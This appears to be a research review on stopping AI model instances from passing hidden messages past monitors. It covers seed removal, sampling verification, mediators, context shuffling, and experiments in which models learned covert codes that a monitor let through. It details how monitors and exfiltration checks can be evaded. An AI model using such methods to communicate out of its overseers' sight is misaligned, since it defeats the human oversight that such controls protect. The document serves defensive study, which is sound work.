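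The next step is to keep seeds and the sampler's internal state out of the context. They can appear in configuration files, error messages and logs, which a coding agent may be able to read. The monitor should still receive them, because it needs them to check the sampling.

The next things to remove are shared nonces and exact timestamps. A nonce is a number that software uses only once, such as to tell one request from another. The operator can give each instance its own identifiers and keep the table that links them. A rounded time is often enough for tasks that need the time. A time of day in microseconds has 86.4 billion possible values, or about 36 bits, while a time in minutes has 1,440. If a task needs exact times, as debugging a network does, the operator should make sure that the monitor's log contains the same values so that they can't serve as a secret key.

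Some tasks also need random numbers, for example to shuffle a list or draw a sample of records. Motwani and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off in removing randomness, because agents also use it for legitimate coordination and for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. They suggest that trusted tools could supply random numbers for these purposes. Such a tool could give each caller a fresh value, record it for the monitor and limit repeated requests. The tool achieves little if the instance can also get random numbers from a website, and Motwani and colleagues think that restricting outside services may be feasible only with a list of approved ones.

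The last step is to have an outside party set the sampling settings and seeds, then check that the system used them. Otherwise the operator relies on the server running the model to follow all the earlier steps.

### Checking that the sampling was honest

Rinberg and colleagues designed such a check to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out through its answers. A gateway logs every prompt and output with its seed. A separate verification server picks some records at random and runs each prompt and output through a trusted copy of the model. The server then regenerates the sampler's random numbers from the seed, works out which token an honest sampler would have picked at each position, and compares it with the token the user received.

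The verifier can process a finished text in a single pass, which makes checking several times more efficient than writing. It can also check a random sample instead of every message. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one such message. Sampling works only if nobody can predict which messages the verifier will pick.

Honest servers produce mismatches too. Computers round numbers, and the order in which a chip adds them up can vary with the load, so two nearly tied tokens may change places. When tokens differ in their tests, Karvonen and colleagues find that there are typically only two or three alternatives. An attacker can hide data in these near-ties, but not much. Rinberg and colleagues consider a simplified case in which 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one. If the decoder lacks the seed, and the attacker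 has little time to search for convenient outputs, the capacity is about

0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token,

or 20 bits per 1,000 tokens. They warn that an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties. Under their general method, which does not need this simplification, they estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

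At 0.02 bits per token, sending model weights would be slow, but a 256-bit key takes only 12,800 tokens, perhaps a few dozen answers. A defender worried about small secrets has to combine evidence from many responses, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) describe a monitor that starts with a score of 1. It raises the score when a response contains mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding, and otherwise lowers it or leaves it unchanged. They calibrate the changes on honest traffic so that an honest server's score should not grow on average. If it does not, the probability that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. With an allowance for calibration errors, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee no longer holds if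 the prompts, model or server software change.

The monitor's success depended on whether the attacker knew the seed. It caught an attacker without the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. An attacker with the seed could limit its changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. On Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught this attacker within 250 responses, even at the highest rate tested, 0.0304 hidden bits per token. At roughly 280 tokens per response, 250 responses would carry about 2,000 hidden bits, enough for seven 256-bit keys.

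These results are a strong reason to keep seeds away from anything that might tamper with the output. The server needs random numbers to pick tokens, so they cannot be withheld from it entirely. In the strictest design that Rinberg and colleagues propose, a trusted system releases the random number for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token.

All three projects guard against a tampered server, not against the model. Karvonen and colleagues want to catch companies that serve a cheaper or faulty version of a model, and Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's own intended behaviour. Suppose the weights make the model choose the third closing sentence 99% of the time when the secret value is three. The trusted copy has the same weights, so it computes the same 99%, and the message passes the check.

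The check is still useful against an agent that can change the software it runs on, since that agent can tamper with the server too. An operator can also use it to test whether the server used the seeds it was supposed to. On two 8-billion-parameter models, Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. Fingerprints of a model's internal activations can't replace this check. They show that the model could have processed the text, but a server could produce any text and compute matching fingerprints afterwards.

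### Random values from an ordinary context

A model can still produce random-looking values after every seed and random number generator is removed. Motwani and colleagues present a theorem that a model can sample from any distribution without a source of randomness, provided its input is sufficiently unique. The proof relies on cryptographic hash functions, which turn text of any length into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character gives an unrelated one.

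The argument has three steps:

1. The circuit needed to compute a suitable hash function grows only in proportion to the length of the input.
2. The early layers of a large enough neural network could therefore contain that circuit and pass on a random-looking number.
3. The later layers could use this number as a sampler uses a random draw, and so imitate a random choice from any distribution.

A clock reading can provide the unique input. A model that always gives its most likely output could still appear to choose at random, because its input would be different each time.

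The theorem shows that some network could do this, but not that training produces one. In the same paper, GPT-4 could not perform symmetric-key encryption by itself but could with a code interpreter. Computing a hash takes one line of code, so a defender should assume any instance that can run code can do it.

The theorem is less alarming for shared keys than for private randomness, because two instances get the same number only if they hash exactly the same input. If one hashes a time of 09:15 and the other 09:16, their numbers are unrelated.

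However, instances that share a context can replace a deleted seed with other text they both receive. Suppose two instances receive the same 50-line prompt, and one line contains a common seed. If the operator deletes that line, they could hash any of the other 49, or any combination of them. They would still have to choose the same text without communicating, but the first line or the title is an obvious candidate. Removing seeds therefore achieves little while contexts are shared, unless the monitor sees those contexts too. Changing a few lines won't help much either if both instances can use the unchanged lines, so an operator has to consider everything the two instances read.

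### The trade-off with temperature

An operator could also remove sampling freedom by running models at temperature 0. The prompt should then determine the output, so a monitor could regenerate the text and notice if another program had swapped some of the words. In practice, outputs can still vary at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same input gave 80 different outputs. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove most of this variation if the hardware and the rest of the system stay the same.

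Setting the temperature to 0 does much less against a model that hides messages by itself, because its most likely output may contain the message. It can also help copies of a model choose the same convention, because their outputs become more predictable to each other. In tests by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 copies agreed on a complex scheme 20% of the time at temperature 0 and 16% at temperature 1.

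This is weak evidence because the model is old, the difference is small, and agreement on a simple scheme differed in the opposite direction. All the rates in these tests are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials for each. If so, the standard error of the 4-point difference is nearly 8 points, and chance could easily account for it.

Setting the temperature to 0 could make an encoder and a decoder agree more often or less often. In the earlier example, their different instructions lead them to choose among the same three codes in the ratios 6:3:1 and 1:3:6. They match 21% of the time at temperature 1 but never at temperature 0. If both had the encoder's prompt, they would match 46% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperature 0. Because a given pair of prompts either always or never matches at temperature 0, that setting is most dangerous when the operator reuses the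 same template at both ends.

Random sampling also adds noise to the encoder's message. If a code depends on 20 particular words, and the model gives each a 90% probability, the sampler picks all 20 only about 12% of the time. The model can make the words nearly certain or repeat the message, but repetition takes up space, and a monitor that records the probabilities may detect unusual certainty.

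A defender can get most of the benefits of both settings by sampling at an ordinary temperature with an independent, secret seed for each instance. The verifier, which has the seeds, can reproduce the outputs almost exactly. The instances can't use their seeds to predict one another. Their shared tendencies may still lead them to agree on a convention, but this arrangement doesn't make them agree more often than necessary.

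### Channels without a secret agreed in advance

Removing shared secrets doesn't stop public-key steganography, which von Ahn and Hopper treat formally in *Public-Key Steganography* (2004). But the encoder and decoder still need to agree on a method, and the encoder still has to receive the decoder's public key.

A defender can target both requirements. A typical modern public key is 256 bits long, or 64 hexadecimal characters. It looks like other random-looking strings in technical documents, such as file checksums, so a filter can't easily recognise it. An operator can instead remove random-looking strings that the task doesn't need, or replace them with short labels and keep the originals in a table.

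Unless the matching private key was trained into the decoder's weights, the decoder also has to keep it in its context or somewhere it can reach, such as a file or a tool's memory. A monitor with complete access to these places can find the key and read the messages, but one that sees only what passes between the instances cannot.

Two parties can also use key exchange to create a shared secret over a channel that others can read. Each chooses a private number, computes a public value from it and sends that value to the other. Each then combines its own private number with the value it received. Both get the same result, which they use as their key. An eavesdropper sees both public values but has no practical way to compute the key.

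A monitor can see an ordinary key exchange, but Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) argue in *Undetectable conversations between AI agents via pseudorandom noise-resilient key exchange* that AI agents could hide one in normal conversation, assuming the monitor only reads messages. An operator who has removed every shared seed should therefore consider altering messages too.

### Noise and mediators

Key exchange is fragile because a single wrong bit in a public value gives the two parties different keys. Engineers normally protect data from errors by adding redundancy, but redundancy creates patterns. If the hidden bits are supposed to look random, a monitor that finds such a pattern can detect their presence.

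Craver, Li and Yu (2009), in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, worked out how much noise a monitor needs to exploit this. Their example is a video chat with an animated backdrop, where random numbers determine where raindrops fall and someone could replace those numbers with hidden data. They assume that the sender's bits are truly uniform, that the two parties share no secret, and that the monitor knows their coding method and can change a small fraction of the bits.

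The two parties can protect a message from tampering by letting many different strings of bits stand for it. The sender has to pick evenly from all the strings in this group for the choice to look random. But most of the strings lie near the group's edge, just as most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so changing a few well-chosen bits usually turns one message into another. Craver and colleagues derive a formula implying that a monitor can corrupt a 4,096-bit message spread over 70,000 bits by changing about two of those bits on average. Even a monitor that doesn't know which bits are fragile would often succeed by changing bits at random.

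This defence has to run from the first message because, as Craver and colleagues note, the parties can still exchange a key if the monitor leaves gaps. Once they have a key, they can encrypt their error correction so that it looks random too, and the monitor loses its advantage. The proof also covers only truly uniform bits, so it doesn't rule out a method whose output merely looks uniform to any monitor with realistic computing power. Nobody has shown that the result carries over to conversations between language models, where an active monitor has to change words without spoiling the models' work.

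Cryptographers have also designed protocols that prevent hidden messages by sending all traffic through a mediator that re-randomises it (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008, *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*). In some encryption systems, the same value has an enormous number of valid encrypted forms, and anyone can turn one form into another at random without learning the value. A sender could hide bits in its choice of form, but the mediator replaces that choice with its own, so the receiver gets only the value. This works even if the sender and receiver share a key, because the receiver never sees the form the sender chose.

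*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) takes another approach to proofs that reveal only that a statement is true. Each party first publishes a message in a preparation phase, during which it is assumed to act honestly, and this limits what it can do later. Such a phase is hard to imagine for agents that converse freely, because nobody can settle in advance everything they may need to say.

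Re-randomisation is easier to adapt. In the example with four closing sentences, a mediator that knows they are equivalent can replace the encoder's choice with a random one, which cuts the decoder's accuracy to 25%, with or without a key. For structured messages, the mediator can sort unordered lists, standardise spacing, round numbers to the precision the task needs and choose at random among approved phrases. Ordinary prose has no complete list of equivalents, so a paraphraser can only approximate one, and it does not remove a message hidden in the encoder's choice of what to say. An operator who wants protection close to what cryptographers can prove should therefore have instances exchange forms with fixed fields wherever the work permits, with few free choices in each form.

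## Varying contexts so that the two ends see different cues

After an operator removes every shared random value, two instances may still read the same instructions, with the same lists in the same order. This shared text makes some options, such as the first sentence in a list, stand out at both ends, so the encoder and decoder can settle on a code for a hidden channel without communicating. It also lets some decoders recompute the probabilities the encoder used to choose its words. An operator can interfere with both effects by giving each instance a different version of the context.

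### Decoders that need the encoder's prompt

Many of the secure schemes fail when the two prompts differ, because the decoder has to recompute the encoder's probabilities at every step. According to *PURA* (2026), a paper on watermarking AI-generated text, even a trivial edit to the text can put the decoder out of sync with the encoder, and the errors then spread through the rest of the message. Even if errors didn't spread, a decoder that got each step right 99% of the time would complete 200 steps without an error only 13% of the time.

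Some newer methods don't require the decoder to recompute the encoder's probabilities, but *PURA* reports that they often need tens of tokens to carry one bit and are still sensitive to small edits. At 30 tokens per bit, a 128-bit key would take 3,840 tokens.

Contexts already vary somewhat in ordinary deployments because of retrieved documents, hidden instructions and agents' private memories, but *Synchronized Logit Steering* and *ACF* (2026) both describe methods meant to hide messages despite this variation. Mismatched prompts are therefore likely to give less protection over time. They also matter mainly against schemes that calculate exact probabilities, usually with an outside program. A model that hides a message by itself would probably use a code that seems obvious, which depends more on shared cues than on identical prompts.

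### Shuffling the labels

Suppose an encoder and a decoder each choose one of *K* options, which differ only in their labels, and succeed if they choose the same one. If the operator shuffles the labels at random for each end, independently of everything else, their match rate is 1/*K* whatever strategy they use.

To see why, suppose the encoder has chosen an option and the decoder picks a label by any rule. The shuffle is equally likely to have put that label on each of the *K* options, regardless of the encoder's choice, so the decoder's option matches the encoder's with probability 1/*K*. A shared key doesn't help, because the shuffle is also independent of the key.

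For example, a model might choose the first of four labels with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.3 and the last two with probability 0.1 each. Two copies that see the same list match with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36.

With independent shuffles, the rate falls to 0.25. For a model that always takes the first label, it falls from 1 to 0.25.

The argument relies only on shuffling the decoder's list, so in principle the operator could leave the encoder's list alone. But the two orders must be independent. If the software derives both shuffles from the same request number, both instances see the same new order and can still match by position. Rotating a few templates isn't enough either. If the operator randomly assigns three versions of a five-item list, each beginning with a different item, two instances that take the first item still match a third of the time,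 compared with a fifth under thorough shuffling.

Shuffling a short list gives little protection against a long message, because the decoder can try every order (24 for four sentences) until the text becomes readable. Shuffling works best against short messages, or when the operator can reshuffle before every choice.

### Options that stand out under any label

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the limits of relabelling with a game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score one point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, they score 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead, two players who both see that it is the only one of its kind will match every time by pulling it. They then score 0.9 points, compared with an average of 0.11 if they guess among the other nine.

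Suppose the players can sort the options into groups by some visible difference but can't tell the members of a group apart. If both choose from a group of *n*, they match with probability 1/*n*, so their best strategy is to choose from the smallest group. If two of ten stock sentences are questions, the players can match with probability 1/2 by both choosing a question, compared with 1/10 if all ten sentences looked alike. An operator who relies on shuffling therefore also has to make the options alike in length, tone and format.

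Sentences usually differ enough that two instances can undo a shuffle by sorting the list alphabetically, then carry on as before. If the sentences are interchangeable for the task, a mediator can choose among them instead. Otherwise, the instances have to read the sentences, so they can also sort them. Shuffling is more useful for things that mean nothing in themselves, such as item numbers, file names and the order of documents.

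Training can also make agents better at finding cues that relabelling does not change. Hu and colleagues trained agents to play the card game Hanabi, giving each agent its own random relabelling of the game so that arbitrary conventions did not help them score. These agents scored higher with independently trained partners than agents trained in the usual way. Similarly, a language model trained on shuffled lists may have learned to ignore order and look at content.

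In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that several incompatible conventions can work equally well under relabelling, so agents using this method need a common rule for choosing among them. Adding such a rule makes the method optimal, but they object that agreeing on an arbitrary rule beforehand defeats the purpose. They would let designers share general ideas about training but no random seeds, parameters or code. Two copies of a language model share all their parameters, so they may choose the same convention without any prior agreement.

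### More than one attempt

The limit of 1/*K* applies to a single attempt. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied optimal play in repeated coordination games. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain the case where the players have no common labels. Each player must then treat indistinguishable actions alike, so the players start with a 1/*K* chance of matching, but they see the outcome and can use it in later attempts.

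With three actions, the players need at most two rounds to match. Each first chooses at random. If they match, both repeat their choice. If they don't, each rules out the action it took and the action that would have matched its partner's. This leaves both with the same third action, so they match in the second round. With two actions, they can keep choosing at random until they match, and they have an 87.5% chance of doing so by the third round.

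A first success then sets a precedent. Goyal and Janssen object that players can't work out from a single success how to continue. One may plan to repeat the action while the other plans to alternate. Either plan would work if both players followed it, so choosing to repeat already requires a convention. This objection concerns rational players in general. It does little to reassure a defender, because two copies of a model may well share an inclination to repeat what worked.

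An operator can prevent a precedent from forming by changing the labels again before each attempt. Goyal and Janssen illustrate the effect with an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls an action TOP, while the other calls it TOTTOM until a certain moment and BOP afterwards. If each player keeps choosing the label they chose before, their actions stop matching after that moment, and each may accuse the other of having changed. Honest teammates would be confused in the same way.

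### Contexts that partly overlap

Most pairs of contexts are neither identical nor unrelated. Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, asked how well two parties can turn similar data into an identical random string without communicating. One party holds a long string of random bits, and the other holds a noisy copy in which each bit has flipped with probability *e*, independently of the others. Each party has to produce *k* bits that are uniformly random. Whatever rules the parties use, the probability that their results are identical is at most

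2^(−*ke*/(1 − *e*)).

For a 128-bit key and 10% noise, the exponent is −12.8/0.9 ≈ −14.2, and the limit is about 5 in 100,000. If each party used its own first 128 bits, their keys would match with probability 0.9^128, or about 1.4 in a million. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the document the parties start with. Agreement is unlikely because, roughly, each possible key corresponds to a tiny fraction of the strings a party might hold, and noise usually moves a string out of such a small set.

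The table gives the highest possible chance of agreement for other lengths and noise levels.

| Noise | 8-bit key | 32-bit key | 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| 10% | 54% | 8.5% | 0.005% |
| 25% | 16% | 0.06% | About 1 in 7 trillion |

Noise therefore defends well against long keys, poorly against short ones, and not at all against a convention that doesn't have to be random. Two instances that both default to alphabetical order agree perfectly, however much the rest of their contexts differ, because the theorem limits only agreement on results that look random. A monitor can guess alphabetical order too, so the two ends can still share a convention despite the noise, but they can't keep it private.

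Even for keys, the limit no longer holds if both ends share one fact exactly. *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2014) summarises an older result by Gács, Körner and Witsenhausen about parties who receive repeated samples of related data and cannot communicate. Such parties can produce a common random bit if and only if their data have an exact part in common.

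The theorem assumes that noise affects each bit independently, but an operator who edits a prompt template usually changes some lines and leaves others intact. If both contexts contain the same long customer reference number, the instances can hash it to get the same key every time, even if every other word differs. Rewording may also remove less shared information than it seems to, since a language model can often reduce two versions of an instruction to the same short summary.

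The two ends can sometimes also beat the limit by communicating, even in front of an eavesdropper, as Bogdanov and Mossel note. With 10% noise, correcting 128 bits takes in theory about 60 bits of information, which one end could send to the other. Those bits would have to travel through the cover text, and a monitor that recognised them would learn something about the key. Still, a defender who varies contexts but does not alter the messages cannot rely on the figures in the table.

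### What models do with order and content

Experiments with language models suggest that order is a common cue. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, models often explained that they chose the first option because another model would probably do the same. That guess is reasonable if both models see the options in the same order, but shuffling the list separately for each model makes it useless.

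Each question had only three random orders, so two runs used the same order a third of the time. The average scores therefore don't show how much agreement would remain under thorough shuffling. If the researchers drew the orders independently, a model that always picked the first of five options would have an average normalised index of about 2.3, so position alone could account for many of the scores in the table below.

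Answers to single questions show more clearly that content cues survive shuffling. Models that chose Saturday night from a list of times, or Ontario as the only place outside the United States, were responding to the option's content regardless of its position in the list. Agreement rose for both model families in both cities when the prompt told the models to choose as a local would.

| Normalised index when asked to coordinate | Plain prompt | Prompt about local culture | Advice to choose the odd one out |
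|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Amsterdam | 2.24 | 2.59 | 2.39 |
| Qwen, Amsterdam | 1.92 | 2.80 | 2.17 |
| Llama, Nottingham | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.29 |
| Qwen, Nottingham | 2.14 | 2.31 | 1.69 |

The last column shows that a common hint can also reduce agreement. Advice to choose the option most unlike the others raised agreement on the Amsterdam questions and lowered it on the Nottingham ones. Its effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. On the question with Ontario, two runs given this advice matched about 99% of the time when the task was to pick an option, but about 57% when it was to coordinate. An operator can't tell from reading a sentence whether it will raise or lower agreement between two instances.

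The encoder and decoder had the same kind of hint in these experiments. Giving them different hints, for example by naming a different city to each, should reduce agreement if the hints point to different options. It would have no effect if both cities point to the same option, such as Saturday night.

### Four measures and their costs

An operator can vary contexts in four main ways, but all four should count as untested against hidden communication between language models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* measured openly stated choices, and the other support for these methods comes from theory or from schemes that outside programs carry out.

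| Measure | What it takes away | Cost to honest teamwork | Nearest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle lists separately for each instance | Codes based on position | "Option 3" means different things to different instances | The 1/*K* result and models' habit of taking the first option |
| Reword each instance's instructions | Exact phrases, and the identical prompt that some decoders need | Instances may follow slightly different rules | Decoding errors when prompts differ |
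| Give each instance only the documents it needs | Exactly shared facts | Instances can't check one another's work as well | The theorems on common random bits |
| Standardise output formats | Freedom to signal through layout and phrasing | Less room for doubts and unexpected findings | Cryptographic protocols that remove free choices |

Trimming documents deserves priority because the other measures leave in place facts that both instances share exactly. Some overlap is unavoidable, since two instances that handle the same complaint both need information about its subject. But an operator can often divide the work so that one instance reads the full file and the next receives only five figures from it. The drawback is that the second instance can't detect errors in those figures.

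Shuffling lists disrupts legitimate work least if a trusted program translates references between instances. When one instance writes "item 2", the program changes it to "item 4" if the same item is fourth in the reader's list. Ordinary references still work, but a code based on the numbers doesn't. The operator has to exempt rankings and step-by-step instructions because their order matters.

Rewording is riskier because a careless paraphrase may settle an ambiguity differently for two instances. For example, "Refund orders within 30 days" could mean that the customer has 30 days to ask or that the company has 30 days to pay. Names, amounts and legal wording have to stay as they are, so they remain common cues. Varied prompts can also require more computation, because servers can store and reuse their calculations for an opening that many requests share, but not if every opening is different.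 Varying only the later part of the prompt allows this reuse but leaves the opening as a common cue.

A standard format can give the encoder and decoder common cues, because both know its fields and their order. It helps only if it leaves the encoder few choices.

Conventions are useful, so removing them also hurts honest partners. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that must swerve left or right to avoid each other. If their designers train them separately without a shared convention, they crash half the time. An operator should therefore keep the conventions that a task depends on, state them openly and vary the rest. The monitor needs a record of every version and every shuffle so that it still has the decoder's context.

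## Separating instances: messages, memory and feedback

Varying the contexts and removing shared seeds takes away what an encoder and a decoder have in common when they start. If they then work together repeatedly, they can still build a new convention from experience. They only have to notice what worked and repeat it, and neither has to propose a code or predict what the other will find obvious.

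### How success strengthens a code

The standard model of this process is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One player sees a target and sends a signal that has no meaning at the start, and the other uses the signal to pick the target from several candidates. According to *Emergent Communication* (2022), the players can solve the game only if a shared protocol emerges, which researchers can model by letting the players learn. Earlier researchers mostly did this by training neural networks, which changes their weights. Language models can also learn with fixed weights, from the record of earlier rounds in their context.

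In the example with four secret values and four closing sentences, the decoder's first guess has a one in four chance of being right. If the encoder and decoder both learn that it was right, this sets a precedent for pairing that sentence with that value, as in the repeated coordination games described earlier. Learning that a guess was wrong also helps, because it rules out one value for that sentence.

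Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Despite Instructions*, calculate how fast a decoder can learn a code that the encoder never changes. A decoder that treats each sentence separately, keeping correct guesses and ruling out wrong ones, reaches an average accuracy of 50% after 4 rounds, 71% after 8 and 99% after 24. A decoder that also uses the fact that no two sentences share a meaning reaches 71% after 4 rounds and 97% after 8. A small code takes little feedback to learn, because identifying one of 24 possible codes requires about 4.6 bits.

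With a trillion possible messages instead of four, a decoder that treats each message separately stays at 25%, because it almost never receives the same one twice. An encoder and decoder can learn a code in free text only if the encoder reuses its wording or the decoder recognises what similar messages share.

This kind of learning requires repeated exchanges with the same partner, memory of those exchanges and feedback on whether they succeeded. A defender can try to remove any of the three.

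### A code that formed despite a monitor

Dineen and colleagues tested whether current models would learn such codes when their instructions forbade it. In the main task, the encoder works for a security company and the decoder for its customer. In each round, a random one of four network connections is malicious, and only the encoder knows which. The encoder writes a one-sentence summary of a public report that never changes, and the decoder picks a connection to block. The team scores a point if the decoder blocks the malicious one.

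The researchers told the encoder to keep its finding confidential and to state only what the report supported. A monitor read the report and each proposed summary, but not earlier messages. It could block any summary that seemed to disclose the finding or contain a code.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, played all three roles in ten games of 60 rounds. By the end, the decoder blocked the right connection 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the monitor had passed all of the encoder's final messages. When the decoder read the same messages without its history of earlier rounds, its accuracy fell to 26.2%.

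The history therefore worked like a key that the monitor lacked, even though the monitor and decoder were the same model. Dineen and colleagues did not test whether a monitor with the decoder's full history could read the messages.

The task gave the agents a strong incentive to develop a code. The public report contained nothing about which connection to block, so the decoder could beat chance only by finding a clue in the summary. Agents with other ways to succeed might never look for such a clue. Still, nobody gave these agents a code or asked them to invent one.

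Sol remained the decoder and the monitor when the researchers tried other encoders, with ten games for each.

| Encoder | Final accuracy | Same messages, decoder's history removed | Messages the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10% |

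Opus's average combines three games that produced a working channel with seven that did not. Sonnet scored far below chance because a blocked message counted as a failure. Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. Luna's results fit this idea, but Sonnet's mostly reflect being caught by the monitor. In a simpler task without a monitor, Sol could read Sonnet's signals with accuracy well above chance.

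### What made recovery rise and fall

In that simpler task, the encoder chose one of four ready-made summaries, shuffled each round, and the decoder guessed a secret value from 0 to 3. The researchers again told the encoder to keep the value confidential. After 24 rounds, two copies of Sol reached 95%, and six of the nine model pairings beat chance.

To isolate the effect of feedback, Dineen and colleagues continued each of 20 Sol games both with and without feedback after the eighth round, when the decoder was right about 54% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87.5% with feedback but ended at about 58% without it, 29 points lower. The size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 17 to 42 points. Cutting off feedback largely stopped further learning but did not undo what the pair had already learned.

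Withholding feedback from the first round worked better. With Sonnet as encoder and Sol as decoder, accuracy was 65% with feedback and 25% without it. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the true scores with random draws from earlier rounds. It was 24% in those games, compared with 53% in matching games with true scores.

Memory mattered more for the decoder than for the encoder. Two copies of Sol that kept their histories reached about 95%. Clearing the decoder's history throughout the game reduced this to 25%, but clearing the encoder's reduced it only to 39%. Even without a memory, the encoder used one particular sentence for one of the four values almost every time, and a decoder with a memory could learn this pattern.

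Shortening the decoder's memory lowered its score far less than clearing it did. In the incident-response task, a decoder that kept only the last eight of its 60 rounds still scored 95.6%, and one that kept 16 scored as well as one that kept all 60. Eight random rounds include at least three of the four possible findings about 98% of the time, and the decoder can work out the fourth by elimination. The researchers shortened the memory only after the pair had learned the code, so the result does not show that eight rounds would have been enough to form it.

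Old messages can also become readable later. Dineen and colleagues worked out what each sentence meant at the end of the simpler game, then applied those meanings to messages from around the fourth round. This recovered the secret value about 10 points more often than the decoder had at the time. It is unclear whether agents could do the same with their own records, but an operator should still remove old messages from their reach.

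### Codes that work on sight

Clearing memory does not stop a decoder from reading a code that it would work out anyway. In one of the successful games with Opus as encoder, Sol identified 13 of 16 findings without any history, compared with the 4 expected from random guessing. It identified 11 of 16 in one later game with another copy of Sol.

Dineen and colleagues also measured agreement before any interaction, this time allowing the agents to signal. They asked fresh copies of Sol, some as encoders and some as decoders, to match four values with four sentences. The encoders and decoders agreed completely when the sentences were about the weather, 82% of the time when they were about stages of the day, and 65% of the time when they were bland sentences about an inspection.

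Agreement in such a survey did not always hold during play. When an encoder used the most popular code for the inspection sentences, a fresh decoder started at 25%, compared with 100% for the popular weather code.

Larger codes can be obvious as well. Two copies of Sol with 64 weather sentences to choose from matched 87.5% of the time before their first exchange, compared with less than 2% for guessing. There were only four such games, but even the lower results were far above chance.

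Feedback can correct a decoder's wrong expectation about the code. When the encoder used a four-sentence weather code that contradicted the expected one, the decoder's accuracy started at 0%, but it had corrected itself by the eighth round. With 64 sentences and an unexpected code, 24 rounds of feedback raised accuracy only from 0% to 3%. Breaking up partnerships early is most useful against large, arbitrary codes, because a pair can learn a small code in a few rounds and doesn't need to learn an obvious one.

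### Paraphrasing early and late

A defender could try to break a learned code by having a paraphraser rewrite every message. Dineen and colleagues tried this with another copy of Sol that saw only the public report and the message. When it rewrote the final messages of the ten Sol games, the decoder's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%.

The result was less encouraging in three new games where the paraphraser rewrote messages from the first exchange. These pairs learned more slowly, but after 60 rounds they reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% in all the matching games without a paraphraser.

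A likely explanation is that the late paraphraser removed cues the decoder had come to rely on. A decoder that has only seen rewritten messages learns from whatever differences survive the rewriting. Three games are too few to show how often this will happen, but a defender who tests a paraphraser only on an established code will probably overestimate how well it works. Changing the paraphraser periodically might force the encoder and decoder to start again, though the experiment did not test this.

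Rewriting also damaged legitimate content, changing a factual claim about the state of the investigation in 45 of the 160 late rewrites. These errors do not fully explain the fall in accuracy. In the 28 cases where a review found that the original stayed within the report and the rewrite preserved its facts, the decoder's correct answers still fell from 28 to 12.

### Notes and shared boards

Agents can remember a code in forms other than a transcript. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of memory using two copies of gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copies played 200 rounds of a signalling game with eight objects, and in each round the decoder chose among four candidates. They were openly trying to build a code, and both learned the true target after every round. The results therefore concern how memory affects learning a code,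 not whether the agents can hide it.

Every agent could see its last 20 rounds. Some also kept a private notebook, while others read a shared board on which the software listed signals that had worked. With 27 possible messages, pairs with a board averaged 72% in the first 50 rounds, compared with 55% for pairs with notebooks and 40% for pairs with neither. In the last 50 rounds, the averages were 83%, 65% and 66%. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the difference between 65% and 66% is not meaningful.

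The board was the most useful memory for the agents because it gave both of them the same codebook. It would also be the easiest memory for a monitor to read, if the operator knew it existed.

Private notes can preserve a code after an operator shortens the transcript. With 64 possible messages, a pair with notebooks reached 94% while seeing only the last ten rounds. Pairs without notebooks stayed between 34% and 52%, whether they saw 5 rounds or 40. These were single runs, and notebooks did not help in every setting, partly because encoders sometimes changed a signal's meaning mid-run. Even so, an operator who clears transcripts should also clear the agents' notes.

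Limiting the number of possible messages can slow learning. With eight objects and exactly eight messages, pairs averaged 54% with or without notebooks, and early mistakes tended to persist. With 25 messages, pairs with notebooks reached 87%. Talebirad and colleagues explain that spare messages let a pair fix a clash by moving one object to an unused message. Slower learning is another reason to have agents exchange forms with few free choices.

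### Rotating partners

Changing partners should stop a pair from building a private code. If ten encoders and ten decoders pair up at random for 60 rounds, any two will meet about six times. If each encoder has its own four-sentence code and a decoder learns each code by trial and error, the decoder's accuracy will average about 61% after six rounds with one partner. If no pair meets twice, accuracy will stay at 25%.

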